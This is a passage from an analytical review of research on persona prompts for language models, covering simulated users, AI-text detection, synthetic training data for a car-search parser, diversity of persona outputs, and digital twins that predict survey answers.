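| Best prompt, most human-looking of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

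They interpret this as a fundamental conflict between the two goals, which seems too strong. The two methods picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. If the goals conflicted, the overlap should be below chance. Choosing the most similar reply also didn't make the output easier to detect than making no selection. The figures fit better with two nearly unrelated qualities, so that a set of 20 replies rarely contains one that scores high on both. Similarity falls when the prompt improves, which is better evidence of a trade-off, but the fall is small. Selecting for similarity also requires the real reply, which doesn't exist when simulating a new conversation.

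### Why human readers disagree with the classifier

People find the same kind of text much harder to identify. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 participants saw pairs of Reddit threads, one real and one in which a model had written every comment. The threads in a pair had the same structure, usernames and approximate comment lengths. The models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were told to behave like Reddit users but were given no individual personas or sample comments.

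Participants picked the real thread 61% of the time (66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama), slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two threads. Bouleimen and colleagues still count this as a pass, because the 39% error rate exceeds the 30% traditionally associated with the Turing test.

The two experiments used different models and topics, and the matched lengths removed a clue that Pagan and colleagues' classifier could use. But the human readers had an easier task in one respect, because they compared two whole threads and knew that exactly one was real, while the classifier judged single replies.

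Other studies gave people and programs the same texts and still found a gap between them. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), two automated detectors reached 88% accuracy, clearly above human readers. In *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), models rewrote messages to chatbots in the voices of invented users. Ten human raters told rewrites from real messages with 55% accuracy on a small sample, and four model judges scored 51% to 57%. But a trained classifier did distinguish the rewrites from the messages they were based on.

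Classifiers probably detect generated replies better than human readers do mainly because they are trained for it. A classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and can combine many faint differences, such as slightly longer words or warmer language, that nobody would notice in one reply. A reader gets no feedback and mostly judges whether the text is plausible. The most accurate participants in the Collective Turing Test did notice some of the signs the classifier used, mentioning polished or humourless writing, too much agreement and too much explaining.

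A persona prompt can make human judges much more likely to mistake a model for a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then say which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a persona prompt, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without the prompt, they chose it 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an article about the published study. For Llama 3.1 405B, the persona raised the rate from 38% to 56%.

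That prompt specified a character and a way of communicating, and Bergen attributes the models' success to making mistakes like a person would. So the prompt contained instructions for how to behave in a live chat, where a single stiff answer might have exposed the model. A classifier trained on the transcripts might still have distinguished the model from the people.

*Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) found that a persona helped AI answers to a student assignment pass as human on one question but not on another. A language model estimated how likely it was that an AI had written each answer. On a reflection question, the reported effect sizes imply that the model rated a random AI answer as more suspicious than a random student's about 92% of the time without a persona and 73% with one. A prompt that added typos reduced this to 57%. On a short-answer question, the model rated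 real students' answers as more suspicious than the AI's, and the persona raised the AI's average suspicion score from 68.6 to 72.6.

### Taking a simulated user apart

A persona prompt for a simulated user often contains a dozen details. An ablation, which removes or isolates one part at a time, can show which of them matter. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built simulated users who ask an AI assistant for help over several turns. Their prompt includes a personality type, human flaws, communication style settings and "connected memory", which is background that the simulated user knows and the assistant does not. One simulated user is a finance manager working on an acquisition through an Irish company, with notes on tax rates in three places.

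The personality types come from the 16-type Myers-Briggs scheme, not the Big Five. Lv and colleagues chose it because models respond to it reliably. They do not claim that it describes real personalities.

Lv and colleagues ran 40 personas under six versions of the prompt, which gave 240 conversations. A program calculated six statistics from the user's messages, including message length, variety of vocabulary and the average length of follow-up messages relative to the first. The researchers treat this last ratio as a measure of how gradually the user reveals information. No person or model judged the results.

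Removing personality significantly changed only one of the six statistics, by 0.24 standard deviations. Testing five reduced prompts on six statistics makes 30 comparisons, so one or two should pass the 5% threshold by chance. Removing connected memory changed four of the statistics. The follow-up ratio fell from 0.80 to 0.58 as simulated users put more of their text into the opening message. This makes sense because a simulated user with no hidden facts has little left to reveal later. The ratio only counts characters, so it doesn't separate new requirements from small talk.

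Removing personality, flaws and style settings together changed five statistics. Most of these results can be explained without an interaction between the parts, although Lv and colleagues call them synergistic and argue that each compensates when another is missing. For variety of vocabulary, the separate effects of 0.24, 0.15 and 0.13 add up to 0.52, and the joint effect is 0.53. For message length, the sum is 0.42 and the joint effect is 0.43. Effect sizes of this kind don't add exactly, but these two results look like small effects accumulating. The clearest exception is the number of turns, where the joint effect is 0.40 and the sum is 0.08.

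In a further test, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on simulated conversations, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored how well it then handled multi-turn tasks. The score rose from 76.2 before training to 80.3 after training on the full data. It was 78.9 when the simulated users had no connected memory and 78.2 when they had no flaws or traits. This order differs from the earlier test's, but the 0.7-point gap is too small to rank the two. Flaws and traits were also removed together, so the effect of personality alone is unknown.

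Human annotators also read 64 transcripts and guessed whether each user was real. They judged 75% of real users, 72% of fully specified simulated users and 66% of simulated users with a reduced prompt to be human. These percentages are consistent with 32 judgments per group, which would mean the two simulated groups differ by two judgments.

Doan and colleagues tested attributes one at a time instead of removing them. They had four models rewrite each of up to 194 real messages for personas that specified a single attribute. The eight families of attributes were age, gender, education, occupation, hobbies, digital fluency, attitude to AI and sentence length. A model judge scored the 12,845 rewrites for whether they adopted the attribute's style and kept the original request. A rule-based check covered changes of script, such as from Latin to Cyrillic.

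The families performed similarly, with 80% to 82% of rewrites adopting the style and 62% to 65% keeping the request. The choice of rewriting model mattered far more. Style adoption ranged from about 61% for GLM-4.7-Flash to 96% for Ministral-3-14B, but Ministral kept the request only about 38% of the time.

Scores this uniform are a little suspicious. Hobbies scored 81%, though it isn't obvious what writing style a hobby implies. The judge may have given high scores to any visible change of style. The ablation didn't include personality traits or the detailed typing habits in the full profiles, so it provides no evidence about Big Five cues.

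Another of their comparisons suggests that personas change the style of a rewrite mainly through those typing habits. On 800 prompts, a model judge rated 5.5% of rewrites as adopting the persona's style when the profile was a 13-word description with no information about writing, compared with 3.1% when there was no persona. The rate rose to 43.5% with an 83-word profile that described writing style, and to 69.2% with the full 280-word profile, which includes details such as capitalisation, punctuation and typos. The share of rewrites that kept the request fell from 99.8% to 96.1%.

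Adding typing habits also led to caricature. When Doan and colleagues added them to personas from existing collections, the same judge preferred the rewrites to real users' messages by 67.6% to 17.6%, much as the judge in Sawant's blogger study scored imitations above genuine posts. The rewrites contained several times as many greetings, slang words and emoji as the real messages. Doan and colleagues now recommend limiting each message to two such markers.

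## Generating varied training data for a car-search engine

When a language model writes training examples for another program, the examples should be varied and correctly labelled so that the program works well. No single example has to sound like a particular person. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, tested persona prompts for generating such data for Autotrader UK, a large online car marketplace. Big Five cues improved the data in all four comparisons, including those where the prompt already contained other cues. This seems to conflict with the novel experiment, where adding a profile to the best prompt halved the readers' ratings.

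### From search filters to sentences

Shoppers on a car site usually tick boxes for make, price and so on. To let them type a request instead, the site needs a parser, a program that turns a sentence into the same fields. Given the invented query "automatic Honda Jazz under £8,000 with less than 40,000 miles", it should return:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Make | Honda |
| Model | Jazz |
| Gearbox | Automatic |
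| Maximum price | £8,000 |
| Maximum mileage | 40,000 |

The full scheme has 47 fields. Training a parser takes thousands of pairs like this one, and a new service has none. Ventirozos and colleagues therefore took the fields from real searches on the site and asked a language model to write what a shopper might have typed. The fields are then the correct output for that sentence, provided the sentence expresses them.

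GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-weight models wrote the queries. Each model worked through one set of searches under nine types of prompt, which produced 118,098 queries in total. For each prompt type, the researchers trained a separate parser on 10,910 of the resulting pairs of searches and queries, starting each time from Flan-T5-Large, a small Google model. They tested the parsers on 1,214 queries written by nine people.

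The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of returned fields that are correct) with recall (the share of correct fields that the parser returned). A field counts as correct only if its value also matches.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a parser gets the make, model, gearbox and mileage right for the Jazz, but returns £8,000 as the minimum price and adds a request to sort by price. Four of its six fields are right, so precision is 0.67. It found four of the five correct fields, so recall is 0.80, and F1 is 0.73, or 73 on the 100-point scale used below.

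### Turning traits into wording

The researchers translated each Big Five trait into instructions about wording, so the model did not have to work out how an agreeable person would search for a car.

| Trait | What the cue asks for |
|---|---|
| Openness | Exploratory wording, more descriptive words |
| Conscientiousness | Every requirement spelled out, a precise budget |
| Extraversion | Energetic, direct wording |
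| Agreeableness | Polite, softened requests |
| Neuroticism | Hedging, uncertainty, requests for reassurance |

For each query, a program randomly set each of the five traits to high, low or neutral, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles. Neutral traits added nothing to the prompt, so it contained at most five short cues. The paper's list of cues covers only one end of each trait, so it is unclear what a low setting added. A polite and anxious shopper might produce "Could you please find me an automatic Honda Jazz, hopefully under £8,000 and maybe with less than 40,000 miles?"

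This trait prompt works much like a style guide, whereas the general trait definitions in the experiment on imitating a novelist gave the model almost nothing to apply to a sentence. Random personalities also suit the goal of making every query sound like a different shopper, though they are useless for imitating one novelist.

Two more cues concerned wording. The adjective cue listed words the model could use, such as "sleek" or "affordable", provided they fit the search. The syntax cue specified a sentence form, most often a bare noun phrase or a string of keywords, and gave two examples. A fourth, demographic cue had the model write as a person from a given British town, with 3 to 15 characteristics typical of the postcode area, such as age band, income and shopping habits.

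### What each cue added

| Other cues in the prompt | F1 without Big Five | F1 with Big Five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.98 | 77.99 | +2.01 |
| Adjectives | 77.70 | 79.40 | +1.70 |
| Syntax | 76.91 | 79.05 | +2.14 |
| Adjectives + syntax | 78.55 | 79.62 | +1.07 |

Eight of the nine prompts form a full grid, so this design can measure the effect of the Big Five cue separately alongside each of the other cues, which the novel experiment could not do. Ventirozos and colleagues checked the gains by repeatedly resampling the test queries, and all four 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

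The gains from the three cues overlap somewhat. If they simply added up, the prompt with all three would score 75.98 + 2.01 + 1.72 + 0.93 = 80.64, about a point more than its actual 79.62. Most of this shortfall appears only when all three cues are present. The interaction between Big Five and adjectives alone is 79.40 − 77.99 − 77.70 + 75.98 = −0.31, and between Big Five and syntax it is +0.13. Returns diminish as cues are added, but no cue lowered the score in any combination. The full set scored only slightly higher than Big Five plus adjectives (79.40), and the difference could easily be chance. A parser trained on a mixture of all nine prompt types, with the same number of examples, scored 79.36.

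Ventirozos and colleagues tested the demographic cue only by itself. It scored 79.19, which is 3.21 points above the plain prompt and 1.20 above the Big Five cue alone, so the experiment gives little reason to think that personality is the best single cue for this purpose.

They give two reasons for not combining demographics with the rest. One draw already adds up to 15 characteristics, and they expected the combination to exceed their prompt budget. They also cite a study in which mixing complete personas reportedly degraded the results, but they concede in their limitations section that it is not evidence for or against their choice. Length is the only remaining reason, and any of these six models would easily handle fifteen short phrases.

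No prompt in this experiment combined traits with demographics, and none contained a life story. This matters for the comparison with the novels because the results don't rule out that a combined profile would have made the data worse.

### Why the Big Five cue helped

The measurements only partly support variety as the explanation for the gains in F1. The syntax cue diversified the phrasing far more than the Big Five cue did, yet it raised F1 the least, by 0.76 points on average. The Big Five cue hardly changed the share of distinct word pairs but widened the vocabulary from 1,799 to 2,582 different words in samples of equal size. Across the nine prompts, neither measure of repeated phrasing tracked F1.

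Parser performance correlated much better with how closely the training queries resembled the test queries. Annotators wrote 87% of the test queries after reading a short scenario about a shopper, written by another language model. They tended to write full sentences, and 59% of all the test queries used "I" or "my". Adding the Big Five cue to the plain prompt raised the share of generated queries with "I" or "my" from 11% to 19%, and the average length from 15 to 21 words. Ventirozos and colleagues also compared the sets by meaning, and found that the closer a prompt's queries were to the scenario-based ones, the better its parser did (rank correlation 0.92).

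Real shoppers write differently. Over one month, searches typed on the site averaged fewer than five words, and only 5% used "I" or "my". Typical searches were "BMW 330i" and "electric corsa". Adding the Big Five cue to the plain prompt made the generated queries less like these searches. The correlation between similarity to real searches and F1 was 0.35, too weak to distinguish from zero with nine prompts.

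Part of the gain may therefore come from matching the style of the test. The best evidence against this is a subset of 156 queries that annotators wrote freely, without a scenario. On these, the Big Five cue raised F1 by 1.9 to 2.6 points in three of the four comparisons and by a negligible 0.2 in the fourth. But nobody scored a parser on the real traffic, so it is unknown whether the cue would help the search engine's actual users. The study also had no control prompt of equal length, so it is unclear how much of the gain came simply from adding instructions.

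Doan and colleagues trained an assistant on persona-styled data on a much larger scale and got a more modest result. They restyled the user messages in about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. On capability benchmarks, an assistant trained on the restyled data did about as well as one trained on the original. It did better in comparisons of equal-length replies to real users' prompts, and its replies adapted more closely to each user's style.

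### Queries that lost part of the search

A varied query is harmful if it no longer matches its fields, because the parser then learns from wrong labels. To look for such queries, Ventirozos and colleagues took 9,000 synthetic queries, spread evenly over the nine prompt types, and selected the 927 that no parser read perfectly in any training run. Three model judges then voted on whether each query was faithful to its fields or had dropped, added or changed something, which the researchers call hallucination.

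| Prompt | Queries no parser read perfectly | Judged hallucinated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 85 | 24 | 28% |
| Plain | 73 | 23 | 32% |
| Adjectives | 72 | 24 | 33% |
| Big Five + adjectives | 82 | 30 | 37% |
| Demographic | 129 | 48 | 37% |
| Syntax | 127 | 48 | 38% |
| Adjectives + syntax | 116 | 46 | 40% |
| Big Five + syntax | 120 | 50 | 42% |
| All three | 123 | 52 | 42% |

The percentages are shares of the hardest queries only. The counts show no advantage for the Big Five cue over the plain prompt, although Ventirozos and colleagues present the 28% as a point in its favour. Each prompt contributed about 1,000 queries, of which the judges flagged 24 for Big Five and 23 for plain. The Big Five share is lower only because that cue produced more queries that were hard but faithful. It added variation without visibly reducing accuracy, while the syntax and demographic cues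 roughly doubled the number of flagged queries.

The judges were also too strict. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the cases and, after rechecking some, agreed with the judges on only 24 of the 40 they had flagged.

Dropped requirements were the most common fault. Noun phrases and strings of keywords leave out small words such as "under" and "from", so "Honda Jazz £8,000" could mean a minimum or a maximum price. In other cases the model reversed the meaning, turning a minimum price of £500 into "under £500". The demographic cue also caused details of the persona to appear in the search. Given a search with no location or price, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a request for the cheapest Volvo XC40 within 30 miles of Doncaster, the persona's home town.

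### Whether personal detail creates variety

Many people who generate synthetic data use long, specific personas because they assume more detail yields more varied text. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested this in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, using 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from PersonaHub, a very large collection of model-written personas. Each persona had a fine version, such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and a coarse version that shortened it to "a PR manager".

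Length complicates such comparisons because longer answers tend to repeat themselves more. In some conditions, the prompt therefore included a word limit equal to the length of a human answer to the same prompt, rounded up to the next ten words. This limit does not control for the length of the persona. One measure is how far a compression program can shrink a set of 100 answers, each from a different persona. Repetitive text shrinks more and gets a higher compression ratio.

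| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, no word limit | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Coarse persona, word limit | 2.51 | 2.24 |
| Fine persona, word limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

Human answers scored 2.51. In Llama, asking for a short answer reduced repetition about three times as much as adding a persona did, and making the persona more detailed made no difference. DeepSeek's answers became slightly more varied with the added detail. By another measure, personas made Llama worse: more long phrases recurred across its answers, perhaps because so many of them opened with something like "As a PR manager".

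The sample answers show how shallow the variation can be. When asked for day trips near San Francisco, Llama recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles away, with no persona, with the coarse one and with the fine one. With the fine persona, it added that influencers love taking photos there.

Personas can affect the content more in other tasks. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a pipeline for generating hate speech for research, where the speaker's identity and grievances largely determine the subject. Adding personas raised the average distance in meaning between texts from 0.42 to 0.58. *DALDALL* (2026) used personas to generate search queries for legal texts. Increasing the number of personas from 3 to 10 made the queries more varied in meaning but more repetitive in wording. Any claim that personas increase diversity should therefore specify diversity of meaning or of wording.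 The car-search parser needed new wordings with the same meaning.

### When different personas give the same answers

A detailed persona can add variety only if the model uses the details. For *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics, hobbies, criminal record and Big Five levels. Eight models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

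Each set of 44 answers is a point in space, and three measures describe the cloud of points. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated persona nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close other real people are. Clumping runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a random scatter and values near 1 for tight clusters. Dimensions is an estimate of how many independent ways neighbouring points differ.

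| | Coverage | Clumping | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse. CoSER-Llama-8B, which its developers trained specifically for role-play, chose the neutral middle option 84% of the time. Answers from MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, were evenly scattered and varied in many ways, but almost none resembled a real person's, so one measure isn't enough. Going from 50 to 1,100 personas barely helped any model, so a larger collection probably won't fix the problem.

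The personas had only three levels per trait, fewer than real people have, which may explain some of the clumping. But Qwen3-32B's answers also split into separate clusters when it received the profiles of the 2,058 real participants.

Models that followed their assigned traits most reliably also exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, personas set high on a trait differed from those set low by 13.7 standard deviations on average. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people. That comparison is too harsh, because such groups are not normally sorted by the trait itself. Assuming a bell curve and perfect measurement, the top and bottom thirds of people sorted by extraversion would differ by about 4 standard deviations, which is still less than a third of the model's gap.

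In free-form self-introductions, the models mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. The count relies on keywords, so it misses cases where a model conveys class through a job or a neighbourhood. None of the eight models was a frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most had 32 billion parameters or fewer.

Biographical cues can also be repetitive before anyone uses them. In *Synonymix* (2026), a model wrote life stories for a simulated population. The facts differed, but the structure and style were very similar. Several stories included a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor. Asking the model for less probable stories did not remove the pattern.

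### Choosing personas that differ from one another

If detail within a persona adds little, the differences between personas may matter more. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this by choosing sets of five personas in three ways. In the first, they drew five at random from a pool of 997. In the second, they picked the five whose descriptions were furthest apart in meaning. In the third, which they call evolution, they had a model repeatedly rewrite personas to make them more unusual, then picked the five in the enlarged pool that were furthest apart.

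Google's Gemma 4 31B then listed 25 alternative uses for each of seven everyday objects, such as a tin can. The spread score below measures how large a region the uses occupy when plotted by meaning. People sorted the uses into distinct kinds, and the next column gives the number of kinds divided by the number of valid uses.

| Prompt | Spread | Kinds per valid use | Valid uses |
|---|---|---|---|
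| No persona | 1.42 | 0.29 | 98% |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 0.33 | 99% |
| Furthest apart in the pool | 1.96 | 0.36 | 99% |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 0.43 | 99% |
| Nonsense personas | 3.14 | 0.38 | 69% |
| Creativity instructions, no persona | 5.15 | 0.50 | 97% |
| Creativity instructions + evolved personas | 6.11 | 0.58 | 98% |

Random personas added little variety, and choosing distinct ones added more. The instructions in the lower rows, which cast the model as an expert and defined a creative use, achieved about twice the spread of evolved personas alone. Adding evolved personas to those instructions increased the spread by a further 19%. The ideas also became less practical, with usefulness falling from 4.30 in the first row to 3.38 in the last on a five-point scale.

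Moon and colleagues created the nonsense personas by replacing the content words of real personas with invented ones. The uses from these personas spread more widely than those from the evolved personas, even after the researchers deleted the invented words from the answers, but nearly a third were invalid. A high diversity score can therefore reflect broken output. Similarly, the syntax cue made car queries more varied partly by removing words the search needed.

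Random personas helped more on five open-ended questions from another benchmark, where they lowered the average similarity between answers from 0.946 to 0.864. Evolved personas lowered it further, to 0.798. On a third task, which asks for ten unrelated nouns, random personas barely changed the score, which was 89.15 with them and 89.13 with no persona.

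## Predicting survey answers from demographics, traits and life stories

Survey researchers need personas that answer as real people do, whereas the personas that wrote car searches only had to differ from one another. Some researchers build a digital twin of each participant and compare its answers with that participant's own. Others only need a group of personas whose combined answers match those of the real population. Extra personal detail has improved digital twins modestly, mostly when it bears directly on the questions. In simulated populations, it has sometimes made the results less accurate.

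### Five hundred answers about one person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins of 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions. Each twin's prompt contained that person's answers, about 128,000 characters in total, including 14 demographic facts, 279 personality-test items, reasoning problems and economic choices. People from this group then took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person's twin.

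Accuracy depends on how far a twin's answer falls from the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.833. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each of 164 outcomes.

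| Personal data in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full data improved accuracy by only 0.002 over 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The model did almost as well with no personal data, presumably because it has learned which answers are common. Its correlation without personal data is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. The accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers score.

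### Why correlation improves and accuracy doesn't

A high correlation doesn't require answers at the right level, as with Cho and Cheong's numerical prompts. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, one answering 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Twins with only demographics might both answer 3, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins with full data rank the two people correctly. On the actual survey question, full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

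A rough calculation suggests that the full data should have raised overall accuracy by only about 0.002, which matches the actual gain. If answers follow a bell curve and the predictions are scaled as well as possible, predictions with a correlation of r have an average error √(1 − r²) times that of giving everyone the average answer. This factor is 0.989 for demographics and 0.980 for full data. The twins' answers were off by about a quarter of the scale, so the difference between the two factors changes accuracy by about 0.002. The nearly equal accuracy is therefore no evidence that the extra data had no effect on the twins' answers.

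Peng and colleagues have a more direct argument that the twins rely on demographic stereotypes. On average, the answers of twins given full data differed from those of demographics-only twins by 0.132 of the scale, and from those of the actual people by 0.252. This is suggestive, but people's answers contain a lot of individual variation that no questionnaire would predict, so even a very good twin would probably be closer to another twin than to the person it represents.

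The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which resembles the persona collapse described earlier. Low variation is partly sensible when predicting individuals, since a forecaster who knows little about someone should guess near the average. But it is a fault in a simulated population, because it leaves out people with unusual views.

Other errors seem to come from the model itself. Twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when people got them wrong, and their answers tended to show more trust in others and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

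Peng and colleagues tried several models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was only 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero. A summary a tenth as long as the full 128,000 characters of data performed about as well. It replaced 44 personality answers with Big Five scores and percentile ranks.

### Adding Big Five scores

In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, Stojanov (2026) tested the Big Five more directly. In the study, 177 people completed a questionnaire covering 91 psychological constructs. GPT-4o then answered it as each person, once using only their demographics and once using their Big Five scores as well.

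Adding Big Five scores had its largest effect on variety, greatly reducing the gap between personas with only demographics, which were too alike, and real people. The match with each person's own answers improved slightly, and the correlations across people rose modestly. Typical errors fell mainly when Stojanov averaged several runs of the same persona, probably because trait scores move the personas apart in roughly the right directions, but any single answer also varies a good deal by chance, which averaging removes.

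This was a favourable test for trait cues, because many psychological constructs overlap with the Big Five. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) used an even easier test, giving four models the true Big Five scores of 125 Facebook users and having them complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as those users. Because the models essentially had to translate five scores back into answers, a failure here is more informative than a success.

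Only GPT-4 used the scores convincingly, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. On those two traits, its answers stayed close to the target for people with low, middling and high scores. Three small open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with 7 to 8 billion parameters) often did little better than a random draw from the general population for people at one end of a trait or the other. All four models are old, and a current one would probably do better.

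Di Cursi and colleagues also replaced the scores with the users' Facebook posts, which helped only sometimes. When Gemma answered one item at a time, its average error on openness was 0.49 points on a five-point scale with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's average error with the posts was similar, at 0.50, but its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. GPT-4 seems to have rated almost everyone as open, which kept its average error low because most of these users were open.

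### Interviews and long survey histories

Interviews have produced much larger gains. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours and the transcript went into the prompt. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the resulting twins scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for twins given only demographics. Twins given both the interview and survey answers scored 0.86.

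Park and colleagues calculated these scores by dividing each twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency over two weeks. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a twin that matches 66% of that person's answers scores about 0.83. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.748 above, but the gain over demographics is clearly larger.

Part of the gain may come from overlap between the interview and the test. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, point out that Park's interviews covered politics, values and family background, which are also survey topics. Someone who discussed their politics in the interview has already answered some of the survey questions.

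In their own experiment, Deng and colleagues interviewed 293 American homeowners about windows and doors for about half an hour, then had digital twins of them predict their reactions to advertisements that the interviews had not mentioned. Some participants answered fixed questions, while others talked to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions.

| | Rating accuracy, demographics only | Rating accuracy, with interview | Words per interview |
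|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 0.726 | 0.742 | 609 |
| AI interviewer | 0.731 | 0.743 | 952 |

The interviews improved the twins' accuracy slightly, though the gain from the AI interviewer could be due to chance. Its longer conversations made the twins no more accurate than fixed questions did. A model judge also checked whether each person's reasons for a rating could be traced to their interview, and twins were more accurate when the reasons were more traceable. Adding the person's reaction to one similar advertisement also improved the predictions.

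Kinzinger and Hartmann found larger gains with ordinary survey data. They built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households since 1984, and tested them on 183 questions left out of the prompts. Each twin had 38 demographic answers and up to 728 others. Adding the other answers to the demographics raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and the correlation by 0.22, averaged over three open models and several prompt formats. The highest correlation was 0.590, three times the average Peng and colleagues found.

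They suggest that the German questions reveal more about each individual. Overlap between the prompt and the test questions probably matters too, because they drew the test questions at random from the same survey. Just over half of the test questions concerned migration, housing or employment, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. If the prompt contains someone's answers about their landlord, for example, the model can predict that they have no mortgage without inferring anything about their character.

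At full length, past questions and answers in their original form produced more accurate twins than a written summary in every comparison. One participant had chosen the lowest of six points on a question about getting annoyed when others demand attention. The summary included only that she does not react with annoyance, so the model had no way to distinguish a firm denial from a mild one. A biography written from survey answers may read more naturally but give the model less information.

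### When a model makes up the details

A simulated survey can still get the totals right if its errors about individuals cancel out. But when a model writes the persona details, the errors tend to go in the same direction. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this by giving models more and more freedom to write the personas.

| Persona type | Contents |
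|---|---|
| Census | Age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data |
| Objective table | Adds education, income, occupation and similar facts, which the model picks from fixed categories |
| Subjective table | Adds political affiliation, leisure tastes and other details in the model's own words |
| Free description | A character sketch that the model writes from the census facts |

One study sampled 1,000 people per state and used six open models to write about a million personas in all. The models then answered as those personas when asked to choose a candidate in the American presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024.

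When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the plain census personas came closest to the real results. Each increase in model-written detail moved the vote to the left, until every state voted for the Democratic candidate. The simulated results for 2016 and 2020 also drifted left, even though the models had probably seen the real results in training. Having one model write the personas and another vote did not remove the bias. Yi-34B, which Li and colleagues tested separately, leaned strongly to the right.

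The drift went beyond elections. With more model-written detail, personas increasingly chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, valued the humanities over science and engineering, and preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to compare with, so these results show that the personas' tastes changed, but not how far they are from the public's.

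Li and colleagues attribute the drift partly to tone. Personas became more positive and subjective as the model was given more freedom in writing them. The freely written descriptions often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship.

The election results may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model chose each persona's political affiliation in the subjective table and may have created too many Democrats. The paper's sample persona, for example, is a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan who is liberal, atheist and a Democrat. Too many such personas would make the Democrats win whatever the tone of the descriptions. Taking party affiliation from real survey data would have separated its effect from that of tone. The census personas may also have done well partly because a prompt with only four facts makes the state prominent,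 and the models can predict how each state usually votes.

### Backstories that match a human survey better

Model-written life stories improved the results in Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. Their method, Anthology, uses base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no post-training. The researchers prompted these models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person answers. In one, a person in their sixties remembers going to school hungry and eating Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk for breakfast, a detail that a model trained to be a cheerful assistant would be unlikely to produce unprompted.

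The method then has four steps:

1. The model answers demographic questions as each storyteller, several times over, which gives a probability for each age group, income level and so on.
2. A program compares every story with every real survey respondent. It multiplies the probabilities of the respondent's characteristics to get a matching score.
3. Each respondent gets the story with the highest score, and the prompt states the respondent's demographics after it.
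4. The model answers the survey questions in order, with its earlier answers still in the prompt.

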